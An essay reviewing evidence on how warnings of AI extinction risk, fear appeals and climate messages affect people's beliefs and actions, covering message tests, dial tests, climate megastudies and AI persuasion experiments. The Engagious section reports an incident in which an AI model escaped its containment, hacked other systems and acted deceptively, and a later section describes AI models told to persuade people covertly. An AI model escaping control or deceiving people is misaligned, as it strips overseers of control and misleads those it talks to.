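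The pooled experiments leave much uncertain about how warnings of extinction affect people. Most tested messages like those in health campaigns, where the danger is personal and the reader can take a recommended step, such as getting screened. Messages worked better when they asked for a single action than when they asked for a lasting habit. A typical warning about AI asks for neither, and many ask for nothing at all. The analysis also measured whether people favoured or took the recommended action, not how probable they thought the danger was. Only 71 of the studies measured fear, so in the others the researchers assumed that a frightening text had frightened people.

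Researchers still dispute the general finding. A smaller meta-analysis in 2013 had reported negative effects, and *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes opponents who say that fear works only in very rare cases because it makes people defensive. There is also much less evidence on actions that take effort or sacrifice than on attitudes. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles, most of them published since 2020. Fear generally improved attitudes and intentions, but only one study measured what people did. In that study, adding a fear appeal to a flipchart about tetanus did not change how many people got the vaccine.

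Vaccination research also seemed to show fear causing strict backfire. *Misinformation lingers in memory* describes an experiment by Nyhan and colleagues in which pictures of sick children, meant to show the danger of not vaccinating, strengthened the false belief that vaccines cause autism. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* later used better measures to repeat one of several experiments in this field that had reported backfire. It found neither the backfire previously attributed to fear nor the backfire attributed to repeating a myth. It used several questions for each belief, because a single question often gives unreliable answers and earlier work had linked single questions to reports of backfire. Polls about extinction often depend on one question too, so a small fall in one of them deserves some suspicion.

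### A fearful article and a hopeful one

In 2023 a master's student at the University of Oxford tested the effects of fearful and hopeful articles about AI. The student randomly divided 1,200 Americans into four groups. One group read nothing, and each of the others read a different article. All three articles explained that AI was advancing rapidly and that future systems could cause a catastrophe if people misused them or they got out of control. The fearful article described only the risks. The hopeful one emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed one began with fear and ended with hope.

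The fearful article raised people's perception of existential risk the most, followed by the mixed article and then the hopeful one. On a scale from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high), 2% of the people who read nothing chose 7, compared with 9% of those who read the fearful article, or about 6 people compared with 27 if the groups were equal in size. The share who chose 1 was a third as large among readers of the fearful article as among people who read nothing. The student also asked how likely an existential catastrophe was within five and ten years, and the groups differed in the same way. So the fearful article changed stated probabilities as well as expressions of concern, at least while people were filling in the form.

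Support for policies followed a different pattern. The student asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. All three groups of readers favoured this more than people who had read nothing. Support was highest after the hopeful article, but the differences between the three articles could be due to chance. The fearful article raised support most for a proposed six-month pause in some AI development. Readers of the fearful and hopeful articles also said they were more likely to look for information or start a conversation about the risks, though these effects were small and nobody checked whether they did.

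People who read the hopeful article were more likely to think regulation would work, and the student concluded that this belief explained at least part of their support for it. Witte's model predicts this. However, the student randomly assigned only the articles, not readers' beliefs about whether regulation works. Somebody who already favours regulation is likely to think it effective, so either view could have led to the other. The finding that people who felt more fear saw more risk has the same problem, because a person who already believed in the danger would probably report both.

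Because the experiment used only one article for each tone, it also can't separate the effect of tone from that of content. Learning that capable people are working on a problem gives readers a reason to think the danger is smaller, however the article makes them feel. If the hopeful article raised perceived risk less, its readers may have been responding to its information rather than its tone. The articles could also have differed in vividness. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes another experiment, in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read a story about harm from AI. All the stories increased concern, but those about identifiable victims did so significantly more than those about statistics, apparently because readers found them more vivid. To isolate the effect of fear, the Oxford student would have needed several fearful and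 several hopeful articles that reported the same facts.

In the Oxford experiment, readers found the fearful article less credible than the other two, and those who found an article less credible also saw less risk. This resembles the discount the LessWrong commenter described, but the fearful article still raised perceived risk the most.

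## Which AI risks people say would move them to act

All three articles in the Oxford experiment were about catastrophe, but campaigners can talk about jobs, children or electricity bills instead. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that AI safety advocates were turning to social media videos for the general public, after a decade in which wealthy donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on winning over elite institutions. It also cited the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans now working on AI safety, which had found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among its concerns about AI.

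On October 20 and 21, 2025, Seismic asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI risks would make them act. It ran the test with Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. The test did not measure whether the messages changed participants' beliefs or whether participants acted.

### Choosing the best and worst of four

Trippenbach and colleagues wrote three messages of similar length on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions. For each question, they saw four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

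Market researchers call this maximum difference scaling. Suppose the four messages are about jobs, children, inequality and extinction, and someone picks jobs as the most persuasive and extinction as the least. Those two choices settle five of the six comparisons between pairs of messages. Jobs ranks above the other three, and children and inequality each rank above extinction. Only the order of children and inequality remains unknown.

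The simplest score for a message is

(times picked as best − times picked as worst) / times shown

Each person answered 15 questions that each showed four of the 18 messages, so each message appeared about 3,500 times across all respondents. If people picked a message as best 1,200 times and as worst 500 times, it would score (1,200 − 500) / 3,500, or +0.2.

This method avoids acquiescence because respondents have to reject a message in every set. But the scores are purely relative. Every question produces one best and one worst message, so the scores average out to about zero, and some theme has to finish below zero even if all 18 messages would move people to act. The top message could also be weak, if the other 17 are weaker. And someone who finds a jobs message only slightly better than an extinction message may still pick it every time.

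### Jobs first, extinction last

Messages about jobs scored highest, and those about children also did well. Those about weapons of mass destruction scored modestly, while respondents more often picked inequality, mental health and existential risk as least persuasive. Existential risk scored lowest overall and came last or second to last in most demographic groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth out of six.

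The mental health theme scored poorly largely because of one message: "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without it, the theme's average rises to zero, meaning people picked the other two messages as best about as often as they picked them as worst. If one awkward message can lower a theme's average that much, three short messages can't represent every way of describing extinction.

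A longer explanation might do better. In a pilot study by Wilson, people spent three minutes reading an article that explained superintelligence. Afterwards, 52% said they had become moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and 56% said they had become more supportive of federal regulation. These people were judging their own change of mind, so the figures are weaker evidence than probabilities people give before and after reading.

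Trippenbach and colleagues also held focus groups, which cast some doubt on the winning theme. People cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Someone who finds a message about jobs the most compelling of the four may therefore respond by retraining rather than by taking political action.

A British trial supports this doubt. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post by a technology founder who is new to AI safety, describes a randomised trial from March 2026 by Social Change Lab, a group that studies protest movements. The Lab had 3,467 British adults read about harms from AI and measured their willingness to act. On an index where environmental harm scored 100, jobs scored 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. The scores are relative, so 14 doesn't mean that 14% of readers would act.

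Extinction came last again in another country, apparently with a different method. The Lab's funding proposal, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, describes a plan to show different harms to separate groups. If the Lab kept to that plan, its readers never had to weigh extinction against jobs, so extinction's low score wasn't just a product of forced choices. But jobs scored well below a theme that Seismic hadn't included, and a campaigner who relied on the American test alone would have missed that theme.

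### Saying and doing

People are not very good at predicting what will move them. LSE's *New insights on how climate movements can use social media* (2026) describes a field experiment with more than 350,000 Facebook users. People had said that polite invitations to climate events would motivate them more than urgent instructions, but the urgent advertisements motivated people more. Seismic's respondents may have similarly misjudged which AI risks would move them to act.

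The founder argues in the post that behaviour confirms the British ranking. PauseAI, which campaigns against extinction risk, drew about 300 people to its largest protest, in London in February 2026. Around the same time, a petition in a small Pennsylvania town gathered more than 1,800 signatures against a planned data centre and stopped the project. The comparison is uneven, because attending a protest takes far more effort than signing a petition. The petitioners also had more power over the outcome. They could block a building that needed local permission, whereas 300 people in London can't stop several companies from developing superintelligence.

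### Three explanations for the low score

Trippenbach and colleagues base their first explanation, that people avoid reminders of death, on terror management theory. The theory, which three psychologists proposed in 1986, is that people control their fear of death by holding on to their self-esteem and their culture's view of the world, so someone who has just thought about dying should defend that worldview more strongly. In a well-known 1994 experiment, American students who had written about their own death favoured the writer of a pro-American essay over the writer of an anti-American one more strongly than other students did.

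In Many Labs 4, published in 2022, Klein and colleagues tried to repeat that experiment with 1,550 participants at 17 laboratories. The reminder of death did not have the expected effect, whether or not the laboratories had advice from the original researchers. Defenders of the theory replied that the effect reappears without the laboratories that had too few participants. The failure weakens the theory's best-known finding, and Tannenbaum and colleagues had already found no support for its predictions about frightening messages. But the experiment doesn't directly show how people react to warnings about AI, since the students were judging essays about America.

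Seismic's own results also fit the theory badly. Weapons of mass destruction are a reminder of death too, yet they outscored inequality and mental health. People will also pay close attention to a death they can picture. Focus group participants kept bringing up Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers who killed themselves after long involvement with chatbots. Worldwide searches for "AI suicide" rose sharply after news of such deaths, while searches for "AI extinction" rose only a little, even when the Center for AI Safety published its statement.

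The researchers suggest that people underestimate exponential growth, which could be why scenarios of rapidly improving AI sound unrealistic to them. Something that doubles every year is 1,024 times as large after ten years, but someone who expects it to keep adding the first year's increase will predict that it is only 11 times as large. Even educated people who know about this mistake make it, and many forecasters have underestimated AI progress. However, a person can correct this mistake and still doubt that AI will kill everyone. The sceptics in the eight-week debate expected AI to surpass people at most mental work this century, but put the risk of catastrophe near 0.1%.

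The remaining explanation is that people have no personal experience to connect with an AI takeover. It fits the ranking better, because nearly everyone knows what it would mean to lose a job or a child. It also fits the experiment in which stories about individual victims raised concern about AI more than statistics did. But the original research was about memory. Psychologists found that people remember a word better after considering whether it describes them, which doesn't show that they will act on a danger if it resembles their own life.

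*The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, looks like a counterexample because it did affect public opinion. Trippenbach and colleagues answer that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and that millions of people then alive remembered bombed cities. If that explains the film's effect, warnings about AI should become more persuasive once AI has visibly harmed people.

Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that any of the three mechanisms applies to AI. Perceived probability would also explain the ranking. Most people think extinction from AI is unlikely, and it makes sense to act on a likely danger before an unlikely one. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 0.1% and of losing their own job at 30% could prefer the message about jobs even if fear of death played no part. Researchers could check this by asking respondents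 for those probabilities first. If extinction still came last among people who thought it likely, disbelief could not be the cause.

It isn't clear whether concern has been falling. In the post, the founder cites Seismic for a drop in concern about losing control of AI from 67% to 36% in two years. Trippenbach and colleagues also cite Seismic, but describe concern as steady at around 60%. Polls can differ this much when their questions differ, so neither figure shows that years of warnings have put people off.

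### A real incident in the middle of the script

In the summer of 2026, the research firm Engagious tested an argument that combined everyday harms with extinction. It used dial tests, in which people turn a dial up or down while they listen, so researchers can see which passages win them over. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) covers two rounds, on July 28 and 29 and on August 13 and 20, with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Engagious doesn't name a client or give the number of participants. The main script argued for safety rules. Engagious also wrote a "techno-optimistic" script for the other side, which participants found weak.

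The script began with current problems, including jobs, data centres and harm to children. It then covered the risks that people might use AI to cause a catastrophe or that AI might threaten humanity by itself, and ended with proposals for regulation. In July, its evidence for the catastrophic risks was that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't.

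Between the rounds, the full extent of what Engagious calls the Hugging Face incident became known. An OpenAI model had escaped the closed environment meant to contain it, hacked others and acted deceptively. In August, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of these events. Most participants hadn't heard of them, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the new account had "a sizable persuasive effect" and that people stopped dismissing future dangers as scaremongering.

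This looks more like people changing their beliefs than anything in Seismic's test does, and the change seems reasonable. When an executive calls AI dangerous, listeners may suspect the executive is advertising how powerful it is, so the warning gives them little evidence of danger. An AI system actually breaking out is stronger evidence, because it would be much less likely if such systems were easy to control. The sceptics in the eight-week debate had asked for roughly this kind of evidence.

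But Engagious also changed other parts of the script. The August version admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction, and participants responded by naming films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Terminator*. It also replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which users didn't believe about themselves, with the claim that AI is dehumanising. Because Engagious made several changes at once and the groups were small, it's impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from the incident. Participants turning a dial in a focus group could also easily have given the responses they thought the researchers wanted.

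Engagious recommends starting with current problems, then moving to emerging ones and then to future ones. Before the research, it already expected to need to start with current concerns, and it describes no version that began with extinction. The tests therefore show that this order can work, but not that it works better than the reverse.

Participants in July supported all six policies in the script whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies included government testing of AI systems, compulsory incident reporting and an emergency "kill switch". Strong support for such rules in a poll is therefore a very poor measure of how many people expect a catastrophe. Conservatives accepted regulation grudgingly and preferred specific rules to "more regulation". Some conservative men worried that American rules would not restrain China, and most of those men supported a binding international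 agreement.

### The far future or one's own lifetime

Some people work on existential risk because of longtermism, which is not among the reasons that campaigners test. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future, perhaps thousands of years away, is a key moral priority. A longtermist can argue that extinction is far worse than other disasters because it would prevent all the lives that might otherwise follow.

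In 2022, the AI researcher Neel Nanda advised people not to bring up distant descendants when they introduce AI risk. If AI has even a 1% chance of causing human extinction within our lifetimes, he argued, that is reason enough to work on it under most moral views. With eight billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Nanda thinks a newcomer will accept only so many strange ideas, so if there is room for just one, it should be that the danger is real. Scott Alexander similarly argued that year that speakers don't need to mention distant descendants, because the danger threatens the listener and everyone they know.

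Critics raised two good objections. Longtermism takes a couple of sentences to explain, while Nanda's own short case for AI risk ran to more than a page, so he may have chosen the harder idea to sell. The value of the work may also depend on future generations after all. One reader supposed that $100 billion would lower the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. Counting only people alive today, that is

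$100 billion / (8 billion × 0.001) = $12,500

for each life saved, compared with about $4,500 for a programme that prevents malaria. Another reader thought that $10 billion would be enough, which brings the price down to $1,250 and makes Nanda right. Nobody can measure such a price with any confidence. But most listeners aren't comparing charities, and for them Nanda's argument doesn't need to beat malaria prevention.

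The philosopher William MacAskill, who wrote a book defending longtermism, replied to Alexander that different listeners respond to different ideas. He added that many people hate the idea of AI risk and see it as a doomsday cult, and that it is hard to guess by reasoning alone which ideas will catch on.

Surveys by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, mostly support Nanda and Alexander about the label. The organisation asked roughly 2,100 American adults how much they liked various causes, showing some only a name, some only a description and some both. Longtermism was the least popular cause in all three groups, so its name alone doesn't explain its unpopularity. "Global catastrophic risk reduction" was fairly popular even when people saw only the name.

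A later survey showed about 1,200 British adults names and descriptions together. On a seven-point scale, the average ratings were 6.00 for AI safety, 5.95 for global catastrophic risk reduction and 4.75 for longtermism. One person's rating of AI safety would be higher than another person's rating of longtermism about 78% of the time, and higher than another person's rating of global catastrophic risk reduction about 51% of the time. People were also least interested in learning more about longtermism.

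Almost anyone can approve of reducing catastrophes while thinking them very unlikely. One of the American surveys tested whether mentioning the end of humanity makes a cause less popular. About half of 1,400 people read a mild description of each cause, and the rest read a more controversial one. For pandemics, the controversial version warned of diseases that could destroy humanity, and people liked it about as much as the mild version. For several other causes, the controversial version was less popular. Rethink Priorities suggests that the pandemic warning may have sounded less alarmist after Covid-19, or people may just know that pandemics happen.

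MacAskill's warning about armchair guesses also held up. Rethink Priorities set up prediction markets on six of its comparisons, and the markets favoured the wrong answer in four of them. The market probabilities implied that about four of the six favoured answers would be right.

None of these surveys compared a message about the far future with one that told readers that AI might kill them. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude from their test that "diffuse or long-term threats" fail to hold people's attention. Nanda and Alexander would answer that extinction from AI is neither diffuse nor long-term if it could happen in the listener's lifetime. A message that said this plainly might score better than an abstract one, or it might strike more people as absurd.

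### Winning support for the wrong policies

The main objection to leading with everyday harms is that companies could accept remedies for those harms and go on building superintelligence. Age checks might satisfy a parent who worries about chatbots, and compensation or retraining might satisfy a worker who fears losing a job.

Trippenbach and colleagues hope that public pressure over harms such as teenage suicides will lead to safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers, all of which would also help against catastrophic risks. They compare this to the way air quality, biodiversity and energy security came to be seen as a single issue, "the environment". But they concede that campaigns could stop at parental controls and content warnings, which would calm the public without giving governments any power over catastrophic risks.

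The founder's post offers a British precedent. Molly Russell's father spoke publicly about the harmful material Instagram had shown his daughter before her death, and the debate gradually shifted from bad content to how companies design their platforms. The Online Safety Act that followed covers far more than the case that prompted it, and the government has since extended it to chatbots, but it is still a law about what online services do to their users. An outcry over chatbots might lead to a similarly broad law that did not address whether anyone may build superintelligence.

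How much voters' motives matter depends on the policy. Residents who block a data centre because of its noise and water use slow the growth of computing power as much as they would if they feared extinction, at least until the company builds it somewhere else. Government testing doesn't depend on voters' motives either, as long as the testers look for dangerous abilities. Motives matter more for an international halt to superintelligence, which would have to last for years while companies promised new medicines and higher incomes. Someone who had supported the halt only to protect their job could reasonably change sides if offered a good enough pension.

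Some campaigners expect people who join for everyday reasons to accept the extinction argument later. One person who spent about a year at PauseAI began with that view and gave it up. A speaker who recruits people over jobs also risks losing credibility if they discover that the speaker was mainly worried about something else. Engagious's script avoids this by mentioning the catastrophic danger in the same conversation. Judging by Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, this is unlikely to distract people from the everyday harms.

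## Climate appeals and petitions: how agreement and action come apart

Seismic asked people which messages would make them act, and Engagious had people turn a dial, but neither checked whether anyone acted afterwards. Climate researchers have measured belief, support for policies and real effort in the same people, straight after the same message.

In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (2024), Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues tested eleven messages and exercises on 59,440 people in 63 countries, mostly online, between July 2022 and July 2023. Some participants wrote a letter for a small child to read in 2055. Others read about recent weather disasters in their own region and described how similar disasters would affect their family. A control group read a passage from *Great Expectations*.

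One of the eleven was a gloomy message of the kind climate campaigners often use. It told readers who worry mainly about starving polar bears, melting glaciers and rising seas that they were "barely scratching the surface of what terrors are possible", even within a young adult's lifetime. Participants rated how anxious, helpless, guilty or hopeful they felt before and after reading it.

### A dull task that paid for trees

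Everyone then rated the accuracy of four statements from 0 to 100, including that climate change poses a serious threat to humanity. They rated their support for nine policies, such as carbon taxes and more public transport, and said whether they would share a social media post about eating less meat and dairy. The sharing result excludes the third or so who didn't use social media.

Finally, participants could work through pages of 60 numbers, picking out every number whose first digit was even and second digit was odd. The researchers paid for one real tree for each page a participant finished, up to eight trees. Participants could stop at any time without penalty. The task is tedious, so finishing a page takes more effort than agreeing with a statement. The project paid for 333,333 trees.

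| Outcome | Most effective approach | Change from the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | Disasters close to home | +2.3% |
| Support for climate policies | Letter to a child | +2.6% |
| Willingness to share the post | Gloomy message | +12.1% |
| Trees planted | None | No increase from any approach |

The gloomy message was the best way to get people to offer to post something, but it also seems to have reduced the number of trees planted. Three other approaches seem to have done the same, including the letter, which did most for policy support, and the local disasters, which did most for belief.

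The result for local disasters gives some support to advocates who want to make extinction feel nearer. But the exercise also gave people evidence that climate change was already doing damage. That evidence could have raised belief even if nearness had no effect, and people warning about human extinction have no local examples to offer.

### How close this comes to a sympathetic response

This experiment comes closer than any other of its size to measuring the reaction that advocates describe. After reading an alarming message about a threat to humanity, people became more willing to do something easy that expresses concern, but put less work into something harder.

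The resemblance is strongest among people who already doubted climate change. The gloomy message made even them more willing to share the post, which takes little effort, but it lowered support for climate policies among people whose belief was low or moderate. This is not backfire in the strict sense, because supporting a policy is different from believing in climate change, and the post was about food rather than whether the planet is warming.

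The comparison with sympathetic listeners doesn't fit most participants. Average belief was already 85.7 out of 100, so few were humouring a claim they rejected. Most were closer to people who believe a warning but don't act on it. They also had no worried speaker in front of them to be kind to. Sharing a post carries a social risk too, since friends will see it.

Effort may also have fallen because people wanted to finish the survey. The four approaches that reduced tree planting were the ones that took longest, and the tree-planting task came at the end of a survey that people expected to last about 15 minutes. Someone who had just spent several minutes on a letter may have been ready to stop. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for the time each approach took, five of the shorter ones appeared to increase tree planting, though some of the negative effects remained. The adjustment is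 a rough guide, because the researchers didn't randomly assign people to spend more or less time on the same message.

The task also left little room for improvement. In the control group, 53.1% of people completed all eight pages, and no message could have raised their score. Across the whole sample the figure was 50.7%. If the twelve groups were equal in size, the average across the eleven groups that received a message was

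(12 × 50.7 − 53.1) / 11 ≈ 50.5%

Together, the messages reduced participation by about two and a half people in every hundred, a small drop that is far from mass demoralisation.

Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest that messages about terrible consequences may have made planting one tree seem pointless. This is again a problem of efficacy, because a reader who has just learned that the seas will flood cities may reasonably doubt that sorting numbers will help. They also considered whether people who had offered to share the post felt they had done enough. The data give that idea little support, since people who were willing to share planted more trees than people who weren't in all twelve groups. But people who care more about the climate would do more of both, so the pattern doesn't completely rule the idea out.

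It does show that the people who expressed concern were not, on the whole, the people who refused to work, though the averages could be read that way.

### Other tests with money and intentions

In *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) tested the ten most-cited climate messages on 13,544 Americans, and measured action by donations rather than by a tedious task. Six of the ten messages changed several attitudes, by between 1 and 4 percentage points, but none increased donations to environmental causes. Donating takes almost no time, so lack of time can't easily explain why the messages didn't increase donations.

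Other researchers report better results, partly because they measured something easier. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 approaches on 7,624 Americans. Some increased both sharing and people's stated intentions to act, for example by eating more vegan meals or volunteering, without making anything worse. The 63-country experiment would also have looked more encouraging if it had measured only intentions. *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, January 2026) tested public, political and financial advocacy for the climate. According to The Stanford Daily's *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds* (2026), the study had 31,324 participants, and positive messages motivated people to act together.

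One climate experiment also comes close to a comparison that nobody seems to have published for AI, in which two groups get the same argument but only one hears talk of saving the world. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* told some of its 10,527 participants that scientists agree humans are changing the climate. It told others the same thing and added that scientists agree it is a crisis. The longer message did no better or worse than the shorter one, whereas it should have done worse if talk of a crisis put people off.

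The plain message corrected people's ideas about what scientists think by 0.47 standard deviations, but it raised their own belief in climate change by no more than 0.10 and had no direct effect on their support for public action. Telling people that hundreds of AI researchers signed a warning about extinction may likewise inform them of what researchers think without doing much to change their own beliefs or their support for action.

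### Dire warnings and a just world

In 2011 the psychologists Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer reported a result closer to strict backfire. They argued in *Apocalypse Soon?* that predictions of catastrophe threaten people's belief that the world is just, orderly and stable. A disaster that harms children who did nothing to cause it is unfair, so people who strongly believe in a just world can resolve the conflict by deciding that the disaster isn't real.

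The Association for Psychological Science's *global warming warnings can backfire* describes an experiment in which students read a news article about global warming. Half read a version that ended with apocalyptic consequences, and the other half read one that ended with possible solutions, such as new technology to cut emissions. Students who read about solutions were more open to believing in global warming.

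For the other experiment, Feinberg and Willer recruited only 45 participants online. According to Kaplan's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism*, half of them unscrambled sentences such as "Somehow justice will always prevail", and the others unscrambled sentences that said the opposite. All then watched two campaign videos. In one, a train speeds towards a small girl. In the other, anxious children imitate a ticking clock while they describe the devastation to come. Afterwards, those who had unscrambled the sentences about justice prevailing were 29% more sceptical about climate change than the others and 21% less willing to reduce their carbon footprint.

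Because everyone watched the videos, that difference shows only how the sentences affected people who received a warning, not how warned people compare with people who heard nothing. Each group had only 22 or 23 people, so a few unusual answers could have produced much of the gap.

Willer and Feinberg came to share some of these doubts. In *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change*, Willer, Abeles and colleagues (2021) described the original studies as too small and proposed to repeat them with 6,860 people. They also restated the original finding in a way that changed its meaning. They reported that, among people with a strong belief in a just world, a dire message had reduced scepticism when it presented the problem as solvable and increased it when it presented the problem as unsolvable. On this account, a speaker can describe the catastrophe as vividly as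 they like, provided they also say what would prevent it.

That is close to the theory that frightening messages backfire when they offer no remedy, which Tannenbaum and colleagues' pooled experiments did not support.

Feinberg and Willer both worked with Voelkel on the ten-message experiment. The team first ran five replication studies of three highly cited climate messages, with 3,216 people, and found limited evidence that the messages persuade anyone. In the main experiment, Democrats and Republicans responded similarly, which counts against theories that a message persuades one audience and repels another. The just-world account is one such theory, although it divides people by how strongly they believe the world is fair, not by party.

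Evidence that threatening messages about climate change reliably help is also weak. In an earlier experiment, one such message made young adults see more risk and intend to do more activism. Skurka, Romero-Canyas and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Emotional Appeals, Climate Change, and Young Adults*, using the same materials and a similar sample, but did not reproduce either effect.

The 2011 result is suggestive, but it comes from two small experiments and is a poor reason to avoid dire warnings. The lower policy support among doubters in the 63-country experiment is better evidence that gloomy messages can do harm, but it concerns only policies and depends on how much people believed beforehand. Keith Gaby of the Environmental Defense Fund, which made the videos, told Kaplan in 2011 that strong messages have a place in activating people who already agree, and that view has held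 up.

### Signing a petition after seven minutes with an AI

Experiments in which AI systems tried to persuade people now provide some of the best evidence on how opinions and actions diverge. An AI can hold thousands of conversations under instructions the researchers control, which would be very hard to arrange with human advocates.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two such experiments with 14,779 British adults, one in September 2025 and one in March 2026. Each participant chatted by text with a leading AI model for about seven minutes. The researchers told the model to get the person to sign a particular petition without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. The control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic, such as recycling or artificial sweeteners.

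The petitions were real and came from organisations such as Save the Children and the Woodland Trust. Their demands included proportional representation, better treatment of mother pigs, limits on facial recognition and the right of asylum seekers to work. The September experiment included one from the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament called "Stop the risk of nuclear war". Participants counted as having signed only if they went to a separate page, entered their name and email address, and agreed to receive updates from the organisation.

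In September, the conversations raised the share of people who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points and led people to give about eight pence more of their bonus to the organisation behind it. In March, with different instructions for the AI and two new topics, the conversations raised signing by 19.7 points. Opinions changed much less. Support for the petition rose by 0.15 standard deviations in March, about half the average effect of the fear appeals that Tannenbaum and colleagues reviewed.

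The effects were fairly consistent across the eight September petitions, so the one about nuclear war did not stand out as a failure. A threat to millions of lives evidently doesn't stop people from signing. But nothing suggests that the AI presented nuclear war as the end of humanity, and nobody asked the signers how likely they thought it was.

Hackenburg and colleagues then asked whether the conversations that changed opinions most also produced the most signatures. In September they compared 15 combinations of AI model and instructions, and in March they compared eight strategies. The correlation between the effect on support and the effect on signing was 0.05 in September and 0.18 in March, and neither was distinguishable from zero.

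Those correlations are very imprecise because they are based on so few points. A standard calculation gives a 95% range of roughly −0.47 to 0.55 for the 15 combinations and −0.60 to 0.79 for the eight strategies, so a moderate link between changing opinions and producing signatures could easily exist.

A direct comparison of instructions is more convincing. In September, the AI raised support by 0.20 standard deviations when the researchers told it to supply facts and evidence, compared with 0.07 under other instructions. Signing rose by about the same amount, 12 points with the instruction to supply facts and 13 points with the others. In March, the same approach was among the best of the eight strategies at changing opinions but the worst at producing signatures, raising the signing rate by 16.2 points.

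The other strategies included stirring up emotion, getting people to imagine how they would regret doing nothing, and telling them they were the sort of person who acts on their values. Helping people plan when and how to sign raised signing by 21.2 points. Leading them through a series of increasingly specific commitments raised it by 20.6 points. The AI did best, at 23.7 points, when it could choose among all the strategies. These differences are modest, and even the worst strategy worked well.

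### Why agreement can rise while signatures fall

People's opinions may still be related to what they sign. The correlations compare messages rather than individuals, and the two kinds of comparison can give opposite results.

Suppose that 100 people hear one appeal and another 100 hear a different one. After the first appeal, 60 people agree with the cause. Half of those who agree sign the petition, and so do a tenth of those who don't:

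60 × 0.5 + 40 × 0.1 = 34 signatures

The other appeal contains better evidence, so 70 people agree with it, but it does less to prompt them, and only 40% of those who agree sign:

70 × 0.4 + 30 × 0.1 = 31 signatures

The numbers are invented. In both groups, people who agree are at least four times as likely to sign as people who don't, yet the appeal that wins more agreement gets fewer signatures.

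Something like this probably happened in the experiments, because the conversations changed opinions mostly among participants who had not supported the petition beforehand, and increased signing mostly among those who had. Hackenburg and colleagues compare this to the distinction in politics between persuading opponents and mobilising supporters. Evidence can persuade someone who doubts a cause, but a supporter already agrees and may only need to be asked to act.

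The researchers caution that they paid participants to talk to the AI, which secured a level of attention that campaigns rarely get. Outside a paid survey, most people would close the window. The actions also required little of participants, and Hackenburg and colleagues don't claim that the same methods would change more demanding behaviour. Some people may have signed because they sensed that the researchers wanted them to, though this is less likely than with a rating because signing involved giving a real name and email address.

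### A pound for Save the Children

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured donations in a later experiment, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They recruited 18 professional canvassers from a British company that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. The canvassers and an AI model each chatted by text with members of the public, who could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers earned £140 an hour, and the best could win up to £1,000.

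The researchers told the AI to use concrete facts to explain how individual gifts lead to measurable results. Compared with people who had a neutral chat, those who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more, and those who talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more.

The experiment can't separate the effect of learning that giving works, which the idea of efficacy predicts would lead people to give, from the effect of everything else the AI did, because every AI conversation about the charity used the same instructions. Participants, whether or not they donated, rated the AI above the canvassers on all seven persuasive techniques they were asked about, with the biggest gaps in helping them plan and drawing out commitments. The canvassers also had to type, though much of their experience was in talking to people. In earlier experiments in the same series, the AI wrote far longer messages,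 almost instantly, and its advantage disappeared when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a human.

The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026 and offered them a new £1 bonus. About four and a half months after the conversation, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on what people gave. In the earlier experiments on political opinions, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a change lasting that long is hard to explain as politeness towards a researcher. But the remaining effect is small, so a listener who really changed their mind during a conversation may have mostly changed it back within a year.

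### What a survey of agreement leaves open

These results limit what most of the evidence about extinction warnings can show. A rise in agreement doesn't mean that a message will move people to act, since the climate messages that raised belief and policy support didn't get more trees planted or increase donations.

A message may lead people to act without changing their opinions. In the March petition experiment, the least persuasive strategy raised support by only 0.02 standard deviations, but every strategy raised signing by at least 16 points. A campaigner who tested those strategies with an opinion survey would have discarded some that worked. So extinction's low ranking in Seismic's test and the small shifts in Hoes and Gilardi's ratings don't settle whether a warning could get people who already worry about AI to act.

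Vlasceanu and colleagues describe a related study in which academics and members of the public tried to predict the results of the climate experiment in the United States. The academics predicted the effects on belief and policy support better than the public did, but neither group could accurately predict the effects on tree planting.

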